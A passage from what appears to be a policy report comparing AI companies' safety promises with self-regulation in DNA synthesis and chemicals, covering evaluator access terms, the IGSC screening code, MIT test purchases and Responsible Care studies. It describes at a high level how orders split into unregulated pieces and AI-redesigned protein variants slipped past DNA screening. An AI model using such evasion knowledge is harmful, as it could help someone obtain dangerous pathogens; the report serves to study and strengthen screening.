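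Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) emphasises Apollo's right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

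That right is useful because readers who know that a company withheld evidence can put less weight on a reassuring conclusion. But they still can't work out what the evidence was, and an employee's account of a skipped test may be information that Apollo can't confirm any other way.

These restrictions affect whether a company has reason to keep a promise. In the inequality C ≤ p × L + B, p is the chance that people who can impose the loss L learn of a breach. Suppose the invented company that breaks even when p is 16% has evaluators in its offices, and they have an 80% chance of noticing a skipped test. If half of their findings survive redaction, the chance that the public hears about it is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, and the company runs the test. If only 15% survive, the chance is 12%, and the company skips the test even though the evaluators would probably notice.

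A company's own board could also impose consequences for a breach. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee will receive all of Transluce's findings unredacted, including any about internal models, and Transluce can take disputes about access directly to the committee. The terms Transluce has published don't require the committee to act on the findings.

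## How DNA synthesis companies agreed to screen orders

Many DNA synthesis companies follow a shared code, whereas AI companies each write their own safety frameworks. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), an industry body whose members agree to screen orders and customers, has maintained this code since 2009. A company must show that it can screen to join.

### What the companies sell

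A biologist who needs a gene can send its sequence to a company, which builds the DNA chemically and ships it. Short strands can arrive within 24 hours in many parts of the world, and gene-length pieces in about a week, according to the Engineering Biology Research Consortium's *Strengthening a Safe and Secure Nucleic Acid Synthesis Ecosystem* (2025). Laboratories use this DNA in work on vaccines, drugs and crops.

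The genomes of many dangerous viruses are public, so someone with enough skill could try to build one without a sample. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the policy debate to 2002, when scientists in New York State announced that they had made infectious poliovirus from published sequence data and commercially available DNA. The virus paralysed or killed mice. In 2018, Canadian researchers reported that they had done something similar with horsepox, a relative of smallpox whose genome had seemed too large for this.

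Few orders come close to giving a buyer a dangerous pathogen. The Engineering Biology Research Consortium's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022) points out that a piece of a pathogen's DNA is generally harmless by itself, and that an attacker would still have to rebuild the organism, grow it and spread it. Some experts argue that hands-on laboratory skill, which people can't learn from a document, remains an important barrier. Screening is meant to stop attackers while they may still need a supplier's help.

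### From an order to a refusal

The codes differ in detail, but a company that follows them does roughly this:

1. Software compares the order with databases of sequences of concern, which are stretches of DNA or RNA that could contribute to a dangerous pathogen or toxin.
2. The company verifies who the customer is, checks the name against government lists of prohibited buyers and looks for warning signs, such as evasive answers about an affiliation.
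3. If either check raises a doubt, a trained person examines the order and asks what the customer wants the DNA for.
4. The company fills the order or refuses it. It may also report the customer to the authorities, which in the United States usually means the FBI.
5. It keeps records of the order and the checks, for at least eight years under the IGSC's code.

Deciding which sequences belong in the databases is difficult. Governments regulate named organisms and toxins, but many of a regulated organism's genes are harmless, and some harmful genes come from unregulated organisms. Companies have drawn up their lists separately, according to *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, so two careful companies can reach different decisions about the same order.

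### The rival codes of 2009

Some DNA synthesis companies screened orders before any code of conduct existed. Blue Heron Biotechnology, founded in 1999, was among the first, and it tried out new screening software after the anthrax letters of 2001.

The industry gained another reason to organise in 2004, when Congress made it a crime to synthesise the smallpox virus without authorisation, with a minimum sentence of 25 years. The law was so broad in its definition of the virus that it arguably covered the harmless one used in smallpox vaccine, and companies feared that filling an innocent-looking order could make them accomplices to a felony.

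In June 2006, a reporter for *The Guardian* invented a company and had a fragment of smallpox DNA sent to a house in London. The fragment had 78 of the genome's roughly 185,000 letters and posed little danger, but the story showed that many suppliers did not screen consistently. Epstein and colleagues think the companies probably saw the story as a warning of how much one scandal could damage them all.

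Blue Heron and six other companies formed a consortium that summer. They wanted to prevent misuse and to lobby for sensible regulation before anything went wrong. They worked out with the FBI how to report suspicious orders, but the group relied on volunteers and eventually became inactive.

Five German companies formed a separate group, the International Association Synthetic Biology, in 2007. Its draft code combined automated screening with review by human experts. Many suppliers already did something close to this, but the experts were expensive. In July 2009, the group said it would publish the final code that November. Soon after, GeneArt and DNA2.0, two of the largest manufacturers, proposed a faster and cheaper alternative, in which software would check orders against a fixed but regularly updated list, with no human review.

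*Nature* called this a "standards war". Critics said the cheaper method was less effective than the screening many companies already did, and its backers withdrew it by September. The German group adopted its code on 3 November. On 19 November, GeneArt and DNA2.0 joined Blue Heron, GenScript and Integrated DNA Technologies in founding the IGSC, whose protocol was very similar to the German one and also included human review.

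The stricter standard won even though two of the largest companies had backed the weaker one. It probably helped that critics could see exactly what the cheaper proposal left out. The companies also knew that the US government was preparing its own guidance, and a draft appeared eight days after the IGSC's launch. The prospect of government action may have made self-restraint more attractive, as in Maxwell and colleagues' study of pollution.

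In Bionity's *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol* (2009), the IGSC's founders promised to compare every order with a Regulated Pathogen Database "developed by the consortium". But according to Epstein and colleagues, the IGSC was still compiling that database, and companies used their own in the meantime.

### How the rules grew

An American government working group had recommended voluntary guidance rather than a law because officials could update guidance as the science changed and would not need to set up a regulator. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued the guidance in 2010 and revised it in 2023, while the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC) rewrote its own protocol.

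| Date | Document | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| November 2009 | IGSC protocol, first version | Screening of every gene order and customer, human review of matches, a right to refuse and report, eight years of records |
| October 2010 | HHS guidance | A government baseline for double-stranded DNA, with warning signs to look for in customers and advice on when to contact the FBI |
| November 2017 | IGSC protocol, version 2 | A shared database with yearly updates; sale of regulated pathogens' DNA only to genuine research institutions; clearer rules on ambiguous matches |
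| May 2020 | IGSC protocol, version 2.1 | A recommendation to screen pools of short DNA strands |
| October 2023 | Revised HHS guidance | RNA and single-stranded DNA; shorter sequences; harmful sequences from unregulated organisms; advice for users, resellers and makers of benchtop synthesisers, machines that print DNA in a customer's own laboratory |
| September 2024 | IGSC protocol, version 3 | Advice on judging whether a customer's purpose is legitimate; limits on sales through resellers; a guide to the relevant laws |

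Voluntary guidance changed more slowly than its supporters had hoped. HHS took 13 years to revise its text, and an attempt in 2018 lapsed. The IGSC took eight years to publish the second version of its own text.

The IGSC's main revisions added duties, though, whereas Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all loosened promises to pause as their models became more capable. The consortium also kept its rule that records be kept for eight years when HHS lowered its own minimum to three. Members already screened orders as part of their daily business, so each revision required somewhat more of the same work.

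The 2023 guidance also shares a problem with the White House commitments. In 2010, HHS refused requests to define sequences of concern more broadly or supply a database of them, because nobody could yet do so consistently. A National Academies study that year found that scientists could not predict from a sequence alone whether it would cause disease. The 2023 guidance extended screening to harmful sequences from unregulated organisms, but it said that a full database of harmful sequences "may not yet exist". A company that misses a harmful sequence can therefore reasonably say that no official list included it.

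### An admission test without a retest

In 2022, the Engineering Biology Research Consortium reported that companies had to demonstrate their screening to join the IGSC, which then had 23 members, but that the IGSC required no further test after admitting them. A company could later cut the staff who review doubtful orders, or fail to keep up with new threats, and remain a member.

The IGSC has tested applicants with two sets of sequences, one small and one containing 1,000. Neither was meant to be comprehensive, and both became badly out of date. *Progress And Prospects For a Nucleic Acid Screening Test Set* describes how an IGSC working group developed a prototype for a new set.

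After a series of workshops with the industry, the Engineering Biology Research Consortium found in January 2025 that DNA suppliers had no way to measure how well their screening worked. It recommended that they explore third-party verification. Even a conscientious supplier can therefore fail to keep its promise without realising it, whereas an AI company usually knows whether it has published a report or paused a training run.

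The public record does not make clear whether the IGSC has introduced retesting since 2022 or has ever expelled a member. The consortium's enforcement still looked light in 2026. Jason Gammack, chief executive of the DNA manufacturer Ansa Biotechnologies, calls the arrangement "largely an honor system" in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*. He writes that companies agreed on how to behave and asked one another to comply.

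Members also seem to learn little about one another's conduct. The IGSC has a channel for sharing information about worrying orders, but the Engineering Biology Research Consortium reported that members very rarely used it. This may be because worrying orders are rare or because companies dislike giving sensitive information to competitors. In Han and colleagues' model, peers could enforce a pledge because each saw what the others had done. IGSC members see a company's conduct only once, through its admission test, and expelling a company would hurt it only if its customers care about membership.

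### What IBBIS and the ISO standard add

One of two newer efforts to reach companies outside the consortium is the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a Geneva organisation launched in 2024. It offers free, open-source screening software called the Common Mechanism. IBBIS chose Switzerland partly so that suppliers would not associate the tool with any one government's system. It also maps the world's DNA suppliers and runs a group that works on common screening standards. The software makes it cheaper for a small company to start screening, but using it is voluntary.

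ISO 20688-2, published in 2024 by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), is the first globally negotiated technical standard with requirements for screening DNA orders. It covers gene fragments, genes and whole genomes. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026) note in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* that no country has to adopt it. Its main advantage over the IGSC's protocol is that companies, buyers and auditors anywhere can refer to it without belonging to an industry group. In June 2026, ISO listed a further part, with guidance on how to carry out the screening, as being at the preliminary stage (ISO, 2026).

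### Why a careful company can lose the order

Screening still costs money, even though free software is available. *Competitive Compliance* (Hovde, Weathers and Franz, 2026) reports that the tools are generally cheap, but that skilled people still have to examine the orders they flag. A 2015 report by the J. Craig Venter Institute, a genomics research centre, estimated that companies flagged about 5% of orders. Simpler cases took one or two hours to resolve, and serious ones took several hours.

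Suppose a company receives 1,000 orders at an invented price of $200 each. It flags 50 and spends an average of 90 minutes reviewing each, or 75 hours. At $80 an hour, the reviews cost $6,000, which is 3% of revenue. If competition then halves the price of DNA while wages stay the same, the reviews cost 6% of revenue. A competitor that skips them can charge less and deliver sooner, and may also get the orders that the first company turns away.

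The pressure is probably greatest in the market for cheap, simple DNA. Hovde and colleagues argue that screening is a relatively small part of the cost of long or complex sequences, because these are expensive to make. Nearly all the suppliers and scientists they interviewed said the greatest burden was not knowing what counts as "good enough" screening. This uncertainty gives companies a reason to screen less if they fear they are doing more than their competitors.

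Suppliers pay for screening, but most of the benefit goes to people who never buy DNA. Hovde and colleagues, who favour a legal requirement, cite a British analysis which found that each £1 spent on mandatory screening would bring £3.50 in security benefits, such as a lower risk of pandemics. B in the inequality C ≤ p × L + B is therefore much smaller for a supplier than for society. A supplier that screens may benefit from a good reputation, but so do competitors that don't screen, as long as nothing goes wrong.

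Only 69 of more than 700 known suppliers have publicly identifiable screening, according to Zakaria and colleagues, who include staff of IBBIS and of SecureDNA, another maker of free screening software. Some of the others may screen without advertising it, but researchers IBBIS interviewed across 15 African countries reported little or no screening by the suppliers they used. Zakaria and colleagues say that companies often fail to screen because of cost or unclear rules, not because they oppose it.

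### Where the 80% figure comes from

Defenders and critics of the voluntary system often say that IGSC members account for about 80% of the market, a figure that dates to the consortium's launch in November 2009. Bionity's version of the announcement says the five founders represented approximately 80% of global gene synthesis capacity, "according to the companies", but does not explain how they calculated this.

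The meaning of the 80% figure soon shifted. The day after the launch, *Gene synthesis companies establish measures to counter bioterrorism* (European Biotechnology Science and Industry News, 2009) described it as a share of the synthetic DNA market. Genetic Engineering & Biotechnology News wrote that the founders produced 80% of all synthesised genes. Capacity, sales and output can differ considerably, since a company may have idle machines or charge more than its competitors.

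By 2022 the consortium had more than four times as many members, and the industry had changed greatly, but the figure was still about 80%. The Engineering Biology Research Consortium cited the IGSC itself as the source of the figure and said nobody knew what share of commercially produced DNA had been screened. Four years later, Hovde and colleagues wrote that experts estimate 20% of orders go unscreened. That estimate may be 100% minus the 80%. If so, it depends on the assumption that every member screens every order and no other company screens any.

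The estimate that members hold 80% of capacity could still be roughly right even though fewer than one in ten known suppliers visibly screens, because a few large manufacturers control much of the bulk market. But the estimate comes from the industry itself and doesn't measure how well members screen.

### The industry's case for its code

The International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC) told a US presidential commission on bioethics that its members had "played a leading role" in assessing the risks of synthetic genes. Good evidence supports this claim. The founders agreed to screen every gene order before the government issued even draft guidance. Epstein and colleagues report that some in the industry thought the 2010 guidance set a lower standard than companies already followed. The IGSC also recommended screening pools of short strands three years before the Department of Health and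 Human Services extended its guidance beyond double-stranded DNA.

Compliance also appears to have been widespread. The Venter Institute's 2015 report found that voluntary compliance with the HHS guidance was "pervasive", at a time when even researchers with federal grants could buy from any company. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University had argued in 2010 that the guidance was adaptable, cheap and ready for immediate use, and that the government should resist calls for stricter oversight, a judgement that looked reasonable by 2015.

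It is harder to say how much of this the code caused. The founders already screened orders, so the code probably had little additional effect on them. It may have had a larger effect on companies that had to build a screening system to join, but nobody appears to have measured this.

The companies also faced some legal pressure. No law required them to screen, but existing laws restricted who could receive DNA from certain pathogens, and a company that supplied the wrong customer could be liable. HHS's *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers of Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA* said that many of its recommendations "serve to remind providers of their obligations under existing regulations". Screening therefore helped companies avoid breaking the law. AI companies mostly lacked this incentive when they made their first safety promises.

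Researchers' test purchases have found serious gaps in screening, even among IGSC members. Leading companies no longer argue that the code is enough. *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*, an open letter of June 2026, credits the IGSC with developing voluntary safeguards in 2009 and asks Congress to make screening compulsory. Its signatories include Gammack, IGSC board chair James Diggans, and the chief executive of Twist Bioscience, one of the largest manufacturers.

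## What tests of DNA synthesis screening found

In October 2023, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) made test purchases of DNA from 38 companies to see whether screening would stop the orders. Thirty-six of the companies shipped the DNA. The FBI knew about the experiment. A *Guardian* reporter had done the same with one supplier in 2006, but nobody had published a test on this scale.

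### Thirty-six deliveries

*Assembling unregulated DNA segments bypasses synthesis screening* (Edison, Toner and Esvelt, 2026) reports the results of a test in which each company received an order for pieces of DNA from a virus or a toxin that US law controls. The buyer had no record of work in molecular biology and gave the office address of a nonprofit that had no laboratory.

Of the 25 companies outside the IGSC, 24 shipped. So did 12 of the other 13. The paper calls these 13 "additional providers", and an opinion piece from the American Council on Science and Health (ACSH) identifies them as IGSC members. (The same piece is wrong to say that the researchers re-created the virus. They did their laboratory tests with harmless substitutes.)

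Members filled the orders almost as often as non-members (92% against 96%), so a buyer could not count on being stopped by a member. The comparison is too rough to show whether members screen somewhat better than other companies. Only 13 members were tested, so one more refusal would have lowered their rate to 85%. The researchers also prepared the two groups' orders differently, which may have made the test harder for one group.

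Only one of the 36 companies asked for evidence that a third party had authorised the purchase. It had recognised the toxin, which the researchers had made easier to detect, and wanted confirmation from a biosafety officer. It then shipped pieces of the virus without comment. Its software or staff probably missed the virus, because a company willing to ask about the toxin would probably have asked about the virus too.

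The researchers later retested eight of the American non-members, this time without disguising the orders. Law enforcement contacts had indicated to the researchers that they would have spoken to each company by then. All eight companies shipped the orders, and none checked the buyer's identity or reported the order.

In the inequality C ≤ p × L + B, the chance of detection p was high for these eight companies, since the researchers and probably the FBI knew what they had done. But the loss L was close to zero, because the companies had broken no law and the paper does not name them, so their customers could not react. Non-members had also made no promise to the consortium, so the 12 members are better evidence of whether companies keep voluntary commitments than the 24 non-members.

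### What a delivery does and does not prove

A member that shipped may have done any of these things:

- missed the sequence
- recognised it, satisfied itself that the buyer was legitimate, and shipped
- recognised it and shipped without checking the buyer, because the order was legal.

Edison and colleagues acknowledge that for most companies they could not tell whether the company had failed to detect the DNA or had decided not to check the buyer. The buyer receives the same DNA in either case. Several IGSC members later told them that they had recognised the sequences but shipped them because the pieces were legal and harmless by themselves.

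The researchers say they designed the orders to be detectable by screening in line with US guidance at the time, so a company that missed the sequence probably fell short of the standard it claimed to follow. But a company that recognised the sequence and looked into the buyer may have done everything its code required.

A member that recognised the sequence but made no check is harder to judge. The 2010 HHS guidance advised companies in that position to confirm the customer's need with the customer's institution. According to Epstein and colleagues, IGSC members had also promised since 2017 to supply DNA from regulated pathogens only to genuine research institutions. Shipping without a check looks like a breach of that promise, unless the promise excludes pieces too small to be regulated. The verdict for most of the 12 members is therefore "cannot be checked from outside".

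The test also exposed a weakness in the code itself. No member had promised to compare its orders with those of other companies, so even a company that followed every step would not have known what the buyer was getting elsewhere.

### The consortium's response

The experiment became public in 2024, and the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* reported on it that June. The researchers concluded that nearly all the screening practices in use in October 2023 "failed to reject" their orders. The IGSC replied in the same magazine with an article whose title called the study "misleading".

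The consortium said that the system had worked as intended, according to Khan and Thorat (2026) in *Red-teaming as an imperative for strengthening synthetic nucleic acid screening*. Epstein and colleagues recount that it also said its members had screened the orders correctly and that companies knew of the customer's link to MIT. If so, the companies had reason to trust the buyer. The people behind the orders were in fact scientists who did not intend to make a weapon.

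Edison and colleagues describe a much less reassuring customer, with no relevant publications and no laboratory. They also point out that almost no company asked for confirmation. A company could have found the link to MIT without asking, so this doesn't prove that it failed to check. But a link to a university is weak evidence that someone needs DNA from a particular virus, and a biosafety officer could have said whether the project existed. Neither account shows what each company knew when it shipped.

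The two sides hardly disagree about the law. The consortium's members said the shipments were legal, and the published paper's main complaint is that they were. In 2024 the researchers emphasized companies' screening. By 2026 they argued that gaps in regulation made screening ineffective "regardless of accuracy", and they credited IGSC members with screening in good faith at their own expense for nearly two decades.

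They also acknowledge that one company cannot see another's orders, and propose an international system to track sales of regulated sequences. They suggest it could be built on SecureDNA, free screening software that began at the MIT Media Lab, where Kevin Esvelt, the paper's senior researcher, works. Esvelt's group therefore has an interest in the proposed system, though this does not affect the number of parcels that arrived.

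Several members said they would lose customers to less careful companies if they asked for authorisation. This explains their conduct, but it is a weaker defence of the code, because a member that keeps its promise only when it loses no orders by doing so won't question the buyers who would object to being questioned. Esvelt and the IGSC's chair, James Diggans, both signed the June 2026 letter to Congress, so people on both sides of the dispute now want a law.

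### What suppliers said about their own checks

Interviews from the same autumn give some idea of what was happening inside the companies. For *Screening State of Play*, Kane and Parker (2024) approached 56 DNA suppliers and related organisations, and 18 took part. Fourteen of the participants were IGSC members, and one was the IGSC itself.

Only seven said that they evaluated their screening regularly or at random. Several of the others thought this unnecessary because staff already reviewed the orders that the software flagged. That review can catch false alarms but not dangerous orders that the software missed. A company could miss such orders for years while believing that it was keeping its promise.

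The interviews also raise doubts about the consortium's admission test. Four of the companies were already members while still setting up their business or screening procedures. A test result from an unfinished system is weak evidence of how the company will handle real orders.

Companies did better at keeping records. All but one of the respondents said they kept their data for at least eight years, the period in the IGSC's code. They were much less prepared to report a suspicious customer. Seven knew that they could contact the FBI, but only four were certain that company procedure called for it. Many said they had never had an order worth reporting, and those that had reported any had done so only once or twice.

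These answers probably make the industry look better than it is. Kane and Parker expect that companies with weak procedures were less willing to talk, and nobody checked the answers against company records. One supplier based in Germany, however, said that the German authorities audited it regularly, sometimes without warning.

### A shared test for the software

A test purchase covers the whole process, from the software to the employee who approves the order. Researchers can also test the software alone by giving several programs the same sequences. *Progress And Prospects For a Nucleic Acid Screening Test Set* describes how an IGSC working group did this with four screening tools between March and September 2023. The sequences came from a group of viruses, a bacterium and a group of fungi, all subject to controls.

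| Sequences from | Tools gave consistent answers | What they agreed on |
|---|---|---|
| Viruses | Nearly 100% | Almost always that a person should review the sequence |
| Bacterium | 88.9% | In more than a third of these cases, only that the sequence's status was unclear |
| Fungi | 98.4% | In nearly five-sixths of these cases, only that the sequence's status was unclear |

The high figure for fungi is therefore misleading. The tools agreed on a definite answer (clear or flag) for only about one fungal sequence in six, and for less than 60% of the bacterium's sequences. Scientists don't know what many of these genes do, and regulators have not said how companies should treat them.

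Agreement among the tools also doesn't show that they were accurate. The four developers compared their tools with one another and settled conflicts by discussion, so a mistake that all four made would count as agreement. But nobody can say that a company's screening has failed without some agreed set of answers to check it against.

Beal and Alexanian (2025), in *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers*, report that experts now agree on how to classify 76.4% of the sequences examined, as either benign or potentially dangerous. The experts disagree about 5.1% and consider the other 18.5% too poorly studied to classify. Beal and Alexanian lead a consortium that wants to turn these categories into a standard. The standard would openly mark disputed sequences, and a company could fail a test only on sequences the experts agree on.

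This would help with a problem that also affected the White House commitments, where a company could defend itself by reading a vague phrase in its own favour. It would also protect careful companies. A supplier now risks losing customers if it questions too many orders, and risks a penalty if it questions too few and a government later takes a stricter view.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology has worked with companies on a small blinded test set, whose answers are hidden from those taking the test. IBBIS and SecureDNA have used it in pilot projects that let suppliers show basic competence. As of December 2025, 19 organisations had publicly said they complied with the 2024 US screening framework, but Beal and Alexanian say there was still no agreed way to verify such a claim.

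Even a perfect score on a test of screening software would leave part of the promise unchecked. The IGSC members that recognised the MIT order and shipped it would have passed such a test, but it would not have covered their later decision about whether to question the buyer.

### The software update of 2025

Screening tools mostly look for similarities to known threats. A team led by Microsoft tested them on dangerous proteins that AI had redesigned, and thousands of the variants went undetected (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, *Science*). The variants were meant to keep the structure of the originals and possibly their function, but an undetected variant was not necessarily a working toxin.

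Before publishing, the team spent two years working on the problem with others in the field, according to Microsoft. Tool developers updated their software, and Khan and Thorat report that detection of such variants rose to 97%.

*The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, a 2026 follow-up, put four of the updated tools through a harder test. Two performed robustly without further changes, and the other two improved after another upgrade. The researchers still think the field urgently needs other screening methods, because AI design tools will also improve.

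This exchange was more productive than the one over the MIT purchases. The people who found the flaw worked with those who could fix it, and Diggans co-wrote the study. They could measure the repair by repeating the same kind of test. Fixing software also costs a supplier much less than questioning a customer who might go elsewhere. The MIT team had privately told suppliers about its findings more than 90 days before publishing them, and some makers of commercial screening software said they would update their systems. Nobody has published a repeat of the purchases to show whether more companies now refuse such orders.

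### Tests since 2023

The Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC) planned a broader series of test purchases for 2024 and 2025. Its *End-to-End Stress Testing (E2EST) of DNA Synthesis Screening* describes orders from customers with different backgrounds, for sequences with different levels of risk. This design could address the argument over the MIT customer. If a company ships a sequence to a known laboratory but refuses the same order from a stranger, its customer checks are having some effect. If it ships to both, a university link probably made no difference.

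EBRC does not appear to have published any results. It planned to brief the people and organisations concerned using an anonymised report, which would help companies correct mistakes without embarrassment. But a buyer who wants to avoid careless suppliers needs their names. Failures reported anonymously have little effect on L, however many tests find them.

A few test orders can identify suppliers that don't screen at all, but ranking the careful ones takes many more. A company that doesn't screen will fail the first test, while one that misses one dangerous order in ten has about a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of passing five independent tests.

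Khan and Thorat note that a few suppliers are also known to test their own systems by attacking them, but that nobody outside the companies knows how thorough these tests are or what they find. In 2023 President Biden told the Department of Homeland Security to develop stress tests for screening, but the department had not produced them by the time the administration changed, according to Epstein and colleagues. In November 2025, EBRC was still asking the government to support tests of the whole process by trusted third parties.

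There is less evidence from outside the United States. The MIT team also bought from foreign suppliers, most of them in countries that had agreed to control exports of the virus and the toxin. These suppliers shipped anyway, perhaps because it was unclear whether the controls covered what the researchers had ordered. The team did not test Chinese suppliers, which by one estimate have 40% of the world market, and no published test purchase from 2025 or 2026 appears to include them.

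### What a buyer could test at an AI company

AI scorecards rely mostly on what companies write about themselves, whereas a buyer can test a DNA supplier's screening without the supplier's cooperation or knowledge. Customers can test some AI promises the same way, because those promises concern something they can use.

| Promise | What a test customer could do | What would remain unknown |
|---|---|---|
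| Block help with biological or chemical weapons | Check, under expert supervision, whether a public model refuses requests that the company says it blocks | Whether the same protection covers staff, contractors and private customers |
| Mark AI-generated images and audio | Generate some and look for the mark | Whether the mark survives every kind of editing |
| Pay outsiders who report flaws | Submit genuine reports that meet the published rules | How the company deals with flaws that its own staff find |
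| Give risky capabilities only to vetted users | Apply with credentials that should not qualify | Whether approved users later misuse their access |
| Keep a released model within a published limit | Run the named test on the public model | What the company knew when it decided to release the model |

The last row would have applied to xAI's limit on dishonesty, because anyone with access to the model and the test could check the score. But testing could not have shown whether the limit covered a coding model.

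A test purchase shows most clearly whether a company kept its promise when the promise was about a result. DNA suppliers promised to follow a screening procedure, so the delivery of an order is only indirect evidence of whether they followed it. If an AI company promises that every image from its public tool will carry a watermark, one image without a watermark shows that the company broke its promise, regardless of the procedures it followed.

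A company can change an AI model overnight, so a good test result may not describe the product that customers use the following week. A tester who gets past a model's safeguards against helping with weapons may obtain dangerous information. The MIT team told law enforcement about its plans and gave suppliers time to respond before it published, and testers of these AI safeguards would need similar arrangements.

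A test purchase would not show how well an AI company protects its model weights, when it finished its safety tests, or whether it considered delaying a release. Outsiders can run more tests to improve their chance of catching broken promises about the public product. But to check promises about what happens inside the company, they need its permission, an employee willing to talk, or a law that gives someone access.

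## Peer sanctions in the chemical and nuclear power industries

Companies can sometimes inspect what outsiders cannot, because they understand one another's work and may let a rival inspect them if the rival allows the same. American nuclear power companies have inspected one another's plants since the 1980s. American chemical manufacturers adopted a common code in 1989 but at first relied on each company to report whether it followed the code. Both industries are dual-use. Chlorine and phosgene, for example, are industrial chemicals that have also been used as weapons.

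### Responsible Care before outside certification

In December 1984, gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. The American public blamed the whole chemical industry, and the share with a favourable opinion of it fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In October 1989 the industry's main trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, adopted a programme called Responsible Care and required every member to join.

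*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) describes the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, which had ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes specified which procedures companies should have, but not how much pollution they should cut. A company could meet the requirement to keep reducing waste by redesigning a chemical process or by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the assessment. A board member of the industry's trade association called the programme's approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel persistent offenders but had never done so, partly because antitrust law limits how far competitors may punish one another.

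In 1992 the Public Interest Research Group tested the promise of openness by telephoning 192 facilities with nine questions about policies that the programme required them to make public (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014, *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*). Only 58% responded, and 17% of those, about 19 facilities, answered every question. The association introduced peer reviews in 1996, but when the group repeated the test in 1998, only a quarter of facilities were willing and able to share the required information.

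### What happened to pollution

King and Lenox used federal data on toxic releases from before and after the programme began. They followed 3,606 facilities, owned by about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. Member firms numbered 130 in 1990 and 160 in 1996, and owned about a third of the facilities.

King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that one pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated what a plant of a given size and type would normally emit each year, and scored each plant on how far its emissions were above or below that estimate.

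The industry's weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the decade, but members did not lead the decline. The annual rate of improvement after 1990 was about 11 percentage points higher than in 1987–89 among non-members, and about two points higher among members. Members also improved more slowly than similar non-members, though this difference was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for all fixed differences between firms. That stricter test relied only on the few firms that joined or left during the period. The study is therefore good evidence that membership did not speed up improvement, but weaker evidence that membership slowed it.

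Members were also dirtier than comparable firms when the programme began. King and Lenox argue that a poor performer has more to gain from joining, because it can learn basic improvements from others and is more likely to face lawsuits, inspections and protests. After an accident, it can point to its membership to show that it followed accepted practice. If outsiders cannot see what each company does, a shared code makes good and bad companies look alike, and a bad one can then make less effort. Members may also have looked dirtier because they reported their emissions more carefully. Large companies and those with well-known names joined more often, since they had the most to lose from the industry's bad reputation.

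Firms chose whether to join, so differences between members and non-members may reflect the kind of firm that joins rather than the effect of joining. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, addressed this partly by using facts about a firm's other plants to predict whether it would join. An earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives the example of Dow Chemical. Local pressure to clean up a plant in New Jersey might make membership cheaper for the whole company without directly changing what its Louisiana plant emits.

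Their published study covers 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001. It estimates that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with an equivalent plant outside the programme. Pollution across all the plants was falling by an average of about 4% a year, so the increase would cancel more than three years of progress. The estimate depends on the assumption that pressure on one plant does not affect pollution at another, which could fail if a company uses the same new equipment at both.

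### Fewer accidents

The same two researchers, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), found in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* that Responsible Care made plants safer. They estimate that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants each year, a 69.3% reduction. When they instead matched member plants with similar non-members, they estimated a reduction of only 0.66 accidents.

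The larger figure needs some caution. The study, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, counts only accidents that killed at least one person or put at least three in hospital. Slides on the study show that member plants had more of these accidents than non-members, at 1.59 a year per 100 plants against 1.12. In the study's model, members would have had 4.31 without the programme, nearly four times the non-members' rate. The result was also significant only at the 10% level, the loosest of the usual standards. Membership probably prevented some accidents in those years, but the number is uncertain.

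A company has stronger reasons of its own to prevent accidents than to reduce pollution. Accidents raise its insurance and liability costs, workers want to avoid them, and managers can prevent some simply by being more attentive. Cutting pollution often requires expensive equipment, and the law did not restrict some of the chemicals involved. In the first section's model, B was higher and C lower for safety than for pollution, so companies had reason to keep the safety promise even if nobody checked.

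### Certification from 2005

When the Duke Chronicle reported Lenox's findings in *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the industry replied that it had replaced the old codes, and cited a "modernized management system" and a security programme with third-party verification. From 2005, every member had to have its management practices certified by an outside auditor every three years.

*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found that certification had no discernible effect on emissions at 821 plants between 1996 and 2010. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities over the same years. Certification should have reduced both if the lack of outside checks was the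 main problem.

One possible reason is that the auditors certified procedures, and a company can document a sound process for reducing pollution, pass its audit and pollute as much as before. For accidents, the 2014 draft by Li and colleagues suggests that the rest of the industry may have caught up with members by then. Whatever the reason, an outside audit alone did not make the programme effective. This should concern AI companies, because the outside review that Anthropic promised in 2024 would also have covered only procedures.

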